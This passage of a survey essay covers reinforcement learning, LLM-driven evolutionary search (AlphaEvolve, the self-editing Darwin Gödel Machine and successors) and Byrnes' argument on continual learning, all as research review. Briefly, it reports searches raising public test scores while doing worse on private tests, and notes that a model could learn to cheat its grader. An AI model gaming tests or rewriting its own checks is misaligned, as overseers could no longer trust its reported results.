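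A second model, Gemma-3-1B, behaved differently. It had learned the two operations separately and also solved none of the 150 problems, but reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu found that the model had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to work, so a score of zero on a test doesn't mean it will fail.

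The evidence is stronger for measuring success on whole problems than for measuring the separate steps. Reinforcement learning helped only where the model sometimes solved a whole problem, but Qu has not yet shown that measuring the steps improves the prediction. Some models failed almost every test of $G$ alone while using it correctly inside longer solutions. Cheng and colleagues give better evidence that the separate skills matter, because their models started with similar scores and gained very different amounts. Both teams used small models and tasks with a known list of pieces. For a mathematical proof, researchers would first have to decide what the pieces are.

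### Knowing when to use a method

A model can also fail on a problem that needs only one method, because it picks the wrong one. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied this in *Select and Improve*, using arithmetic problems with unfamiliar symbols in place of numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards.

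The researchers taught one model to work forwards, one to work backwards, and one to do either at random. All three solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forwards model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards model at about 50%. The model that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which to use. None of the models invented a new method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved a model's use of a method it already knew only when the practice problems were harder than the supervised examples. They count getting better at chaining several steps together as an example of this.

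Evidence from inside larger models fits the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use what it has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to turn base models into reasoning models without retraining them:

1. They used the reasoning model's internal states to sort the sentences it writes into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result.
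2. For each kind, they found a set of numbers that steers the base model towards such sentences.
3. They let the base model write an answer while the reasoning model read along. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's state determined which kind of sentence to encourage.

For models trained by reinforcement learning, this hybrid recovered about 76% of the difference between the base model and the reasoning model, although the team steered only about 5–12% of the tokens. For models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, it recovered about 11%. In the largest pair trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid raised accuracy on school mathematics from the base model's 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. When the team chose the kind of sentence at random, the hybrid recovered only 20–28% of the difference in the two pairs they checked.

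On harder problems the result was weaker than the average, and the two larger pairs trained by reinforcement learning recovered only about 50–60% of the difference. Timing may also take more skill than it sounds, because knowing when to check a step can require noticing that something is wrong with it. The hybrid got its timing from a model that could already solve most of the problems. So the experiment is good evidence that base models can carry out many of the steps, but weaker evidence that they lacked little besides timing.

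The contrast with fine-tuned models fits other findings. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which fine-tuning on reasoning created many new attention heads that contributed to reasoning, while GRPO activated far fewer.

Backtracking shows how a model can have part of a procedure without being able to use it. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the base model Llama-3.1-8B text containing backtracking. They recorded its internal states shortly before each change of direction and compared them with its average state. Adding the difference to the internal state of a reasoning model built from Llama made it write words such as "wait" much more often. Adding it to Llama itself had no such effect. The base model seems to represent something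 relevant to backtracking, which later training taught it to act on.

That reasoning model learned by imitating another model's reasoning, so the result isn't directly about reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues studied only this pair, and the signal they found was often present when the model didn't backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid recovered almost nothing for the same pair, which makes sense if the base model had the signal but lacked the response to it.

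Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning has a simpler cause. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train one set of numbers added to its last layer. This alone gave more than half of the improvement from full training. It mainly made the model begin its answers with "To", and just adding that word to the prompt raised accuracy by 10–11 percentage points. The effect was weaker in a Llama model. A better opening word is neither a new skill nor a new combination of old ones, so gains like this are a reason for caution about any study that measures only a small model's scores.

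### From small models to the frontier

These experiments don't show what reinforcement learning achieves in the largest models, partly because short training runs could miss it. One of the programming models Yue and colleagues tested had 832 steps of reinforcement learning. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, valid shortcuts became common only after thousands of rounds. Until then, the model was mostly getting better at what it already did, so stopping early would have shown only amplification. The two kinds of training are too different to compare directly.

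The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model learned beforehand. Qu reports that in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with partly pretrained models, reinforcement learning alone improved results whether the model had one attempt or many. When fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mostly concentrated the model's answers on fewer solutions. Recent base models have often seen large amounts of synthetic reasoning, so they may start with more of the parts and more whole solutions than the models in these studies. Reinforcement learning might then have less to assemble on familiar problems and be able to start on harder ones.

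The small experiments give the least support to the idea that reinforcement learning will produce new kinds of solution. Models learned to combine operations, compress several steps into one and choose between methods, which is what the middle view means by assembly. They mostly failed when a problem needed a strategy unlike the ones they had practised. Larger models may do better, and one has disproved the unit distance conjecture. But we can't tell from that result how much reinforcement learning contributed without knowing how likely the base model was to find the same argument.

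Repeated attempts are a poor way to find out whether the base model already has the parts. A million attempts at a research proof, at 100,000 tokens each, would take 100 billion tokens, and the base model's chance of success might still be too small to measure. Qu suggests a more practical test, giving the base model the beginning of a correct solution and seeing whether it can finish. If its success rate jumps once it is given a certain step, choosing that step was probably the main obstacle, and reinforcement learning may have taught the model to choose it. If the base model can't carry out a step even when told exactly what to do, it probably lacks a part, and some later stage of training must have supplied it.

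## Can a search loop around a model keep finding new things?

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine its pieces by changing its weights. A search loop can leave the weights alone, because a program outside the model saves whatever works and puts it in later prompts. Most such loops repeat four steps:

1. The program picks one or more earlier results from an archive and shows them to the model.
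2. The model proposes a change.
3. A verifier tests the changed version and scores it.
4. The program adds the new version to the archive, where later proposals can build on it.

This is evolutionary search with a language model in place of random mutation.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, whose archive holds computer programs. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores each new version. If the task is to pack circles into a square, the function might check that no circles overlap and then add up their radii. The prompt contains several earlier programs with their scores, and the model replies with replacements for parts of the code. One Gemini model makes many quick proposals, and a stronger one makes fewer but better ones.

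The evolved program often searches for the answer instead of stating it. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

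AlphaEvolve also found practical improvements. Buntz (2025), in *Why Google DeepMind’s AlphaEvolve incremental math and server wins could signal future*, reports that one of them gave Google's data centers 0.7% more capacity. Another sped up the training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve uses. But those models' weights don't change during a search, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses this to distinguish AlphaEvolve from systems that train on the problem they are solving.

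AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals per search, and testing one can take around 100 hours of computing. It therefore runs tests in parallel and drops weak programs after a quick first check. Its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals and gained nothing from larger language models, but AlphaEvolve's results improved as the team used better models. This fits the middle view, since a better model should supply better parts for the search to assemble.

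People choose the problem and decide what counts as progress. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### A coding agent that edits itself

A *Gödel machine* is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are nearly always out of reach, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of a language model with fixed weights and the code around it, including its tools and instructions. An agent reads records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

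The program favors parents with high scores and few children. As a rough illustration, suppose it divides each agent's score by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has four children gets 8, while one that solves 20% and has none gets 20, so the weaker agent is more likely to be the next parent.

The first agent could only run commands and view or edit whole files. It solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. The new features included editing a few lines at a time, making several attempts at a task, and asking a model to choose the best attempt. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and one run took about two weeks.

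Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When the program kept only the latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. The full system could recover from bad changes, and the line of agents leading to its best result included two temporary drops in score.

Some of the gain was specific to the tasks used in the search. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. Transfer to a newer model worked much better, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks while the evolved one solved 59.5%. The search had produced ordinary code that combined the model's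 abilities in a useful way, and another model could use that code too.

People still supplied the tests and the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. The success of Eurisko, Lenat's early discovery program, also relied heavily on the user to interpret results and remove unproductive rules (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*).

### The successors

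Later systems let the search change more of itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also edit the procedure it uses to improve itself. This lets the method work outside coding, where getting better at the task doesn't automatically make an agent better at rewriting itself. In the main experiments, people still set fixed rules for evaluating agents and choosing which ones to build on.

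The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents for the search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants does. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits it with separating an agent's benchmark score from its potential for further improvement, since an agent might score well because of a trick that its descendants can't build on. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also evolves the evaluators along with the agents, but keeps the evaluators fixed for limited periods so that scores remain comparable.

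Other successors are designed to get better results from a similar loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. *MLEvolve* (2026) writes machine-learning programs for competitions. On representative tasks, it was still improving late in a 12-hour search, after a comparison system had levelled off.

These systems can't be ranked fairly because they use different models, tasks and budgets. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that most self-improvement loops level off quickly and that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. The experiment in which the original Darwin Gödel agent made all the changes is some evidence that a research system can do this. But it covers only 80 rounds, and the evolved agents may simply have been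 better programmers.

### What happens during a search

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 searches by four systems of this kind. The tasks were six mathematical problems and ten from programming competitions, and each search lasted 100 rounds. Typically, a search made a big improvement and then levelled off. The path from the starting program to the best one usually contained only about six changes in mathematics and four in programming, so most of the effort went into branches that did not lead to the best program.

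About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same search. Some of these may be routine lines that many versions need, but the pattern appeared in nearly every run. The models also spent much of their effort adjusting numbers in existing programs, although changing the programs' structure was more likely to raise the score.

A rising score didn't always mean a better program. Competition problems have public tests, which the search can use, and private ones for final judging. On at least 30% of the problems checked, two of the four systems improved their public scores but did worse on the private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained about 1,600 rating points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost about 1,600. This is a simpler failure than the verifier gap, because suitable tests existed but the search couldn't use them.

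### Deciding which experiment to run

Even an accurate verifier doesn't help a search choose what to test next. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, studied this with a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The search edits the program to reduce the trained model's loss on new text, measured in bits per byte. When a language model made the edits alone, with a record of its earlier experiments, the loss fell to about 0.956 after 875 experiments and then levelled off.

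Yu and colleagues added a statistical model that learns from past experiments. For each candidate $x$, it estimates the expected result $\mu(x)$ and its uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. One way to combine them is

$$a(x)=\mu(x)+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$$

where a higher result is better and $\beta$ sets how much the search values uncertainty. Suppose the estimates for two programs are 0.960 bits per byte, give or take 0.001, and 0.963, give or take 0.008. With $\beta=1$, the first could plausibly reach 0.959 and the second 0.955, so the search tests the second. Even if that program does badly, the result makes later estimates more accurate.

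When progress stalled, the language model could also add new features for the statistical model to track. The full system reached 0.934. It also did better than a language model alone in simulated searches for antibodies and drug molecules.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck "is value", meaning the ability to tell which candidates are worth testing. They argue that the language model could already write useful training code and reflect on its results, but without numerical estimates its record of experiments only described what had happened. In a separate comparison, searches that used only the expected result, without its uncertainty, levelled off at a worse score. Extra candidates per round also helped the full system, because it could rank them without running them.

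But the full system changed the proposals as well as the judging. It asked the language model to describe programs through adjustable features and to rethink those features when stuck. Removing this second ability also made the search level off at a worse score. The paper's own mathematics separates the two problems. If $x^*$ is the best possible candidate, $x_A$ the best one the model could currently propose and $x_t$ the one it tests, then

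$$R(x^*)-R(x_t)=\big[R(x^*)-R(x_A)\big]+\big[R(x_A)-R(x_t)\big]$$

where $R$ is the result. The first bracket is the loss from limited proposals, and the second is the loss from choosing badly among them.

Other results in the paper show that the first bracket matters. With a smaller language model and the same way of judging candidates, a search stalled at 0.9965. Having the model reason about its progress before each proposal improved this to 0.9825, and also fine-tuning it on earlier searches improved it to 0.9788. The total improvement of 0.018 is close to the 0.022 gap between the full system and the longer search without it. For antibodies, ranking couldn't select good candidates that the language model never proposed.

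The size of the advantage also depends on the comparison. The paper's headline figure is an improvement 2.4 times larger than that of a language-model search that stalled at 0.977 after about 255 experiments. Compared with the longer search that reached 0.956, the improvement is about 1.4 times larger, assuming the same starting point. So the study gives good evidence that estimating value helps, but weaker evidence that judging is the bottleneck in general. Judging probably matters more than proposing where the model already knows the field well, as with training programs, and less where it doesn't.

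### Why proposals become more alike

The middle view predicts that a search will find things the model doesn't find when prompted many times. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, October 2026) tested this on five tasks, including packing circles and finding short routes. It compared 12 simple search loops with repeated attempts to improve the same starting solution, using the same number of tokens. Some loops won on every task, but others lost, and the best loop differed from task to task. This only partly supports the prediction, because with 12 loops some might win by luck.

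On average, new solutions in the loops became more alike as the search went on. Independent attempts stayed more varied, and the researchers think the difference arises because a loop keeps putting its earlier solutions in the prompt. Among 72 searches on a data-transfer problem, the third that reached the highest scores started slightly more varied than the rest but also lost variety.

Rejecting solutions that were too similar to earlier ones made the loops' solutions more varied but didn't consistently raise the best score. In circle packing, the average best score was 2.44 without this filter and between 2.04 and 2.34 with different versions of it. A search needs a different approach if it started badly, but it may do better to refine a good approach once it has found one.

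The median score of the first 15 solutions helped predict a search's final result. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore used part of the search budget for independent attempts and started the loop from the best of them. This improved final scores by 2–21% across three established search systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, though it doesn't stop a search from narrowing.

The language model may have lost variety before the search even begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights that shared the same base model. They gave each version prompts from 15 tasks and measured how much the meaning of its 16 answers to each prompt varied. These are the average changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

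| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from fine-tuning on examples. The Think version learned from the reasoning of only two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, and training on a broader mixture recovered some variety. Turning off the Think version's reasoning didn't restore variety, so the loss was in its weights.

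Some of the variety that models lose in post-training consists of mistakes. On short programming tasks, only 38% of the drop in variety remained among correct answers. On tasks with detailed formatting instructions, 83% remained, so the correct answers had become more alike too. In creative writing, both post-trained versions beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons, although their stories were much more alike.

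Reinforcement learning alone did little to reduce the variety of answers here, while Yue and colleagues found that it could reduce the number of problems a model solves in many attempts. Both results can be true, because a model can word its answers in many ways and still never solve a particular problem. Karouzos and colleagues didn't put their models in a search loop, but their results suggest that developers who want varied proposals should start with broader fine-tuning data, since changing how the model answers may be too late.

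### When the search also trains the model

A search loop that never changes the model's weights can store what it learns only in prompts and code. *PACEvolve* (2026) lists several newer systems that build learning into the search, including TTT-Discover, which trains the model on the problem while searching for a solution. Training during the search could improve the model itself, but it adds another way for the search to fail.

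Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen models on their own attempts at programming problems, using a program to check the answers. In one long run, the 7-billion-weight model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. This was the score that training was meant to raise, and it would have stayed high if the model had learned to cheat the grader. The problems came from the same collection throughout, so the model wasn't forgetting an old task while learning a new one. Lin thinks that training first strengthened useful habits, then narrowed the model to fragile patterns that had earned rewards.

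Lin then ran ten rounds of 20 steps each, with several remedies. These are the average success rates at the end:

| Method | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reinforcement learning | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| Checking each round before building on it | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| Stopping early and keeping the best version | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | not reported | 20.7% |
| GRPO and early stopping | not reported | 17.0% |

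GRPO, the method that compares successes with failures, helped the larger model carry improvements from one round to the next. Within each round, though, the success rate ended about 17 percentage points below its peak. Combining GRPO with early stopping helped in two of three runs, but in the third the success rate ended at zero. With only three to five runs per method, the ranking of the best remedies is uncertain. The collapses show why the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, which lets it return to any earlier agent, is useful. A training run that overwrites its weights can't go back unless someone has saved a copy.

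Training can also push a search towards safe ideas, because training normally raises the average reward. Suppose one kind of change always improves a program by 1 point, and another improves it by 20 points one time in 100 and otherwise does nothing. The risky change averages 0.2 points, so training favors the safe one. But a discovery depends only on the best result, and 300 tries of the risky change have a 95% chance of producing the 20-point improvement at least once.

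Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, tried to counter this in TTT-Discover. They froze an 8-billion-weight model and trained five small sets of additional weights, called *adapters*. They then rewarded attempts on which the adapters disagreed:

$$\text{disagreement}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is adapter $k$'s prediction for the next token, $\bar p$ is the average of all $K$ predictions, and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. If two adapters both give the same two tokens a 50% chance each, the disagreement is zero because their predictions match. If each gives a different token a 100% chance, the disagreement is one bit. Disagreement is meant to mark places where the model still has something to learn. A second term in the training objective keeps the adapters from becoming identical.

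On four mathematical problems, the variety of solution types averaged 1.42 bits, compared with 0.65 bits for TTT-Discover alone, which is equivalent to 2.7 equally common types instead of 1.6. The best result improved on three of the four problems. This remedy worked more consistently than the similarity filters, perhaps because it rewards unfamiliar ideas without discarding good solutions that resemble earlier ones. The runs lasted only six rounds of training, so they don't show whether the variety would last in longer runs.

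### Applying the test for open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires a system's output to stay both novel and learnable for a given observer. None of these systems has been shown to meet it fully, though several meet an informal version for a while.

For a mathematician, AlphaEvolve's best constructions are novel because they beat everything known before, and learnable because they come with code that people can read. But a search on one problem can't improve on the best possible answer, and many searches stop improving sooner. In Pelleriti and colleagues' 100-round searches, the best program typically appeared around round 75 in mathematics and round 49 in programming. An observer who follows only the best result sees nothing new after that point.

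The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving for most of its two-week run, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would go further. Someone watching its test scores could call it finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about two weeks. An experienced builder of coding agents would find it less novel, since making several attempts and keeping the best is a familiar method. Yu and colleagues' system extended its horizon by revising what it searched over, but any program can train a small model only so well in five minutes.

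People can keep AlphaEvolve going by giving it new problems. Google made it generally available in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a product manager there, so many more people can now do this. Users and AlphaEvolve together might be open-ended for a long time, but the users would be supplying the new problems. A loop that generates its own tasks, as OMNI-EPIC does, or its own evaluators, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does, could in principle remove the dependence on users, but it would need another way to distinguish worthwhile new problems from easy or pointless ones.

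Researchers could measure this more directly with the search records that Pelleriti and colleagues published. They could show a fixed language model the first 20 programs from a search and measure its loss when predicting programs 40, 60, 80 and 100. In an open-ended search, the loss should keep rising from each of these programs to the next, and showing the model 30 programs instead of 20 should lower the loss on all four. Deleted lines often return, which suggests that in many current searches the loss would not keep rising, because a program that reuses old code is easier to predict.

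## Can a model trained to imitate keep learning and form new concepts?

A search loop can fill its archive with better and better programs while the model that reads them stays the same. Most language models have the same limitation in ordinary use. Someone can spend hours explaining a project to a model, and the next conversation will start from the same weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos notes on himself.

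In March 2026, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued that, in practice, a model can't learn how to keep learning by being trained to imitate people. One might hope it could, because people learn all their lives and the training text shows them at every stage.

### Imitating a learner

Byrnes starts with programs that clearly learn, such as AlphaZero and the network DeepMind trained to play Atari games in 2013. Each has one rule for choosing its next action and another for permanently changing its weights so that later actions are better. Such a program can start from random weights, build new skills on old ones and find strategies nobody showed it. Byrnes thinks the human brain belongs to the same broad class.

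Now suppose a transformer watches the Atari program learn the game Breakout over a million rounds, and trains to predict each move. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play whatever move it predicts. Byrnes asks whether it would go on improving over the next ten million moves, until it played in ways its teacher never had. He thinks it wouldn't:

1. The Atari program improves because each round of training changes its weights, and later changes build on earlier ones.
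2. The imitator's weights no longer change. It would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes in its *activations*, the temporary numbers that a network calculates while reading its prompt.
3. Training can find only the transformer that best fits the recorded moves. A transformer of practical size is very unlikely to contain a different large learning program and run it for millions of steps.
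4. The only practical way to find out what such a program would learn is to run it, with real changes to real weights. But anyone who does that is running a learner instead of an imitator.

The third step doesn't apply to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, because its hypotheses include every possible program, and the Atari learner is one of them. So Byrnes is objecting to practical networks, and he accepts that ideal prediction would work.

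Byrnes also accepts that a network can imitate a few steps of learning. A simplified attention head can fit a rule to three examples by making one adjustment of the kind that training makes. He expects a model to be good at imitating an ordinary person, Joe, either as he is today or after a month of studying introductory category theory. He doubts that it can imitate the month of learning itself, at least in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a new field.

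Some researchers say they have trained transformers to imitate a learning process. Byrnes replies that they haven't shown whether the models learned how to learn or just how to play. If you watch a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game and then do it yourself in two, you may just have copied the winning strategy. He suggests training the imitator only on recordings from before the teacher becomes good, then checking whether it gets better than anything it saw. One participant in the discussion offered a chart as evidence that an imitator had done this, but later agreed that they had misread it.

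Another participant had trained a small recurrent network to imitate a method for choosing between slot machines. The recordings it trained on lasted 50 rounds, and the network went on learning until round 100. That method only needs to remember how often it has tried each machine and each machine's average payout, which is 20 numbers for ten machines. This informal experiment suggests that imitation can reproduce a learner with a tiny memory, but it gives little evidence about whether imitation can reproduce one whose memory is as large as a neural network.

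### Reading a textbook with fixed weights

Byrnes often explains the limit with a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that depends on it from a model's training text, then put several linear algebra textbooks in the prompt. Could the model answer hard questions that the books don't cover, and develop the subject further?

He firmly predicts that it couldn't. A sentence about what a row operation does to a matrix means nothing to a reader who knows neither term, and the sentences that explain those terms use other new terms. A student gets past this because her brain changes over weeks of study until the sentences make sense. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to make sense of the sentences again for every token it writes.

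The number of layers limits how far the model can get each time it reads a text. Information in a transformer moves forwards through the text and upwards through the layers. Layer 4 at the 72nd token can use what layer 3 computed at the 12th token, but not what layer 7 computed there. If understanding eigenvectors requires matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication requires matrices, the network has to compute each idea in a higher layer than the idea it depends on.

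Suppose a network has 60 layers and needs ten of them to build a usable version of a new concept from its definition. In one pass, it can build a chain of at most six new concepts, each dependent on the one before. If a subject has a chain of 20 such concepts, adding more textbooks to the prompt won't let the network build them all in one pass.

As of March 2026, Byrnes knew of no one who had run this experiment. He thinks his prediction fits what people already see, such as the billions of dollars companies spend on pretraining data and the trouble models have with large, unusual codebases. He also said mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. The evidence from mathematics has since become less clear. In August, the mathematician James Maynard said that a Claude result on prime numbers seemed to supply the "new real idea" its problem needed,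 according to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*. But one new idea in a proof is much less than a new subject like linear algebra.

### Can notes replace changes to the weights?

Reasoning models write as they think, which removes the strict limit on the number of steps. Each token a model writes becomes input to the bottom layer, so a conclusion from the top layer can influence every layer of the next pass. With $L$ layers and $T$ written tokens, the longest chain of steps grows from $L$ to about $T \times L$. For 60 layers and 10,000 tokens, that is about 600,000 steps instead of 60.

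Each token carries little information back to the bottom layer, though. A token from K2-Horizon's vocabulary carries at most 18 bits, while an internal state of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each takes up 64,000 bits. Byrnes's main answer is that the model's notes are just more pages of textbook. If no page could explain eigenvectors to a 60-layer network that has never seen linear algebra, then a page the network wrote itself couldn't either.

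A critic in the discussion argued that such a page could exist. Suppose the model works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation for its own use. The network stores its activations for that passage and can use them when processing later tokens. If the early layers have already turned the explanation into a compact description of a matrix, the stored activations do much the same job as updated weights. In the invented example, a better explanation might reduce the number of layers needed per concept from ten to three, which would extend the chain from six concepts to 20.

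The critic agreed that current models are bad at this and that pretraining may not teach it. But reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing notes it can use later. The model might learn to try several explanations of an idea, choose analogies that suit it and notice when it has failed to understand.

Much depends on how many layers a model needs to take in a well-explained new concept, and nobody in the discussion gave a measurement of that. Byrnes makes a strong case that existing textbooks and notes aren't good enough, but the argument about layers doesn't by itself establish his much broader claim that no possible text would be.

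A model could also avoid the new concept by translating every problem into familiar terms. For example, multiplying matrices only takes ordinary multiplication and addition. Byrnes accepts that a model can do any calculation this way, but he doesn't count it as understanding. The difference matters because a one-page proof about eigenvectors could become far too long to find when written as arithmetic, which is the problem behind the vocabulary gap.

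The same critic suspects AI could automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, because so many improvements need only ideas that people already have. Byrnes agrees that models can do a lot without new concepts. He thinks someone who had read code day and night for 100 years could finish an eight-hour programming task just by combining things they already knew.

### What the argument leaves open

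Byrnes believes that reinforcement learning, like imitation, can't teach a network with fixed weights to stand in for a long learning process. He also believes that models can't work fluently with many connected concepts that appear only in the prompt.

All of these claims are about models with fixed weights. If a program kept training a model on the model's own conclusions, Byrnes would call the whole system a real continual learner, though he treats whether it would succeed as a separate question. He doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, but he didn't argue for this at length. When someone mentioned a successful system for mathematics, he pointed out that it used a proof checker, while people did mathematics for centuries without one.

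Another participant had also argued for years that learning from the prompt wouldn't be enough. They still thought so, but said this way of thinking had made their predictions worse. They now leaned towards expecting that occasional fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning will be enough for continual learning.

### Models whose reading stops in 1930

Some developers have come close to Byrnes's thought experiment by training models only on text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Linear algebra predates 1931, so the team instead tested whether such models could learn from their prompts to program digital computers, which were invented later.

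The prompt contained a few Python functions, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem in a standard test. The historical models solved some problems, and larger ones did slightly better, but all were far behind models trained on the web. Their correct programs were all either very simple single lines or small changes to programs in the prompt. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoder by copying this function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

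Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows an understanding of inverse functions. The evidence is weak, because induction heads can copy, and a model could easily make the right change by luck in 100 attempts. If it copied the function and picked one of 20 plausible small changes at random each time, it would have a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once.

Talkie can learn more when its weights change. *talkie-1930-coder*, a version fine-tuned on 100,000 records of agents working on software, solved an average of 20 out of 446 real software problems, or about 4.5%, over five runs. This shows that a model with a 1930 knowledge cutoff can learn part of a new field from examples of skilled work, which is much easier than inventing the field.

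We can't tell from these two results how much difference updating the weights made, because the training material and the tests differed. A fairer comparison would put a programming textbook in the prompt of one copy of a model, train another copy on the same book, and ask both the same questions.

A harder test, suggested by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Talkie is a long way from passing it. If a later model succeeded, researchers would also have to rule out leaks of newer text into its training data, because an old book can have a modern introduction and a file can have the wrong date. Talkie, for example, can give some accurate details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

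*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two ways to look for leaks, using 2,344 historical events. Researchers can measure the probability a model assigns to a description of each event. For these models, that probability began to fall for events around the cutoff date, as it should. Researchers can also ask a model about the events, since a correct answer about something after the cutoff suggests a leak.

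Failures are also hard to interpret, because errors in the training text might keep a historical model from making a discovery it could have made with clean text. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on old books transcribed by conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

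### Can a small model discover zero?

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) had much tighter control over what their models knew. They trained models on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, where the questions used only the digits 1 to 9. The symbol 0 appeared in answers such as 10 and 20, but never as a number by itself. The models then had to solve problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

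None of them learned to do this, including a GPT-2-sized model first trained on ordinary English with the mathematics removed. Two publicly available models with about a billion weights also failed when the team gave them new symbols for the digits.

The models did better when the team withheld a digit from the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, in the same way. So the fact that training had taught them never to begin an answer with 0 probably doesn't fully explain their failure. The digit 9 was hard as well. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a model can place a missing digit between its neighbors more easily than it can extend the range. The failure may therefore have less to do with the idea of "nothing" than with zero being at the end of the range.

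The models learned quickly once their training included some examples of zero. With 64 examples, the model pretrained on English got more than 60% of the zero problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. A model without that pretraining needed about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy. Pretraining on language therefore helped a model learn a new concept in a different field, but the model didn't form the concept without examples.

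These models had to answer immediately, so the experiment doesn't test whether written reasoning would help. It is relevant, though, to Demski and Benson-Tilsen's dispute over the BabyLM models, which reached about GPT-2's level from roughly as much language as a person learns from. Zeng and colleagues' model had GPT-2's size and design and still needed dozens of examples to get most of the zero problems right. A network can therefore reach that level of language without becoming quick to learn new concepts. The BabyLM models also went over their data more times, so they needed less text but not necessarily much less computation.

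### Learning from a long prompt

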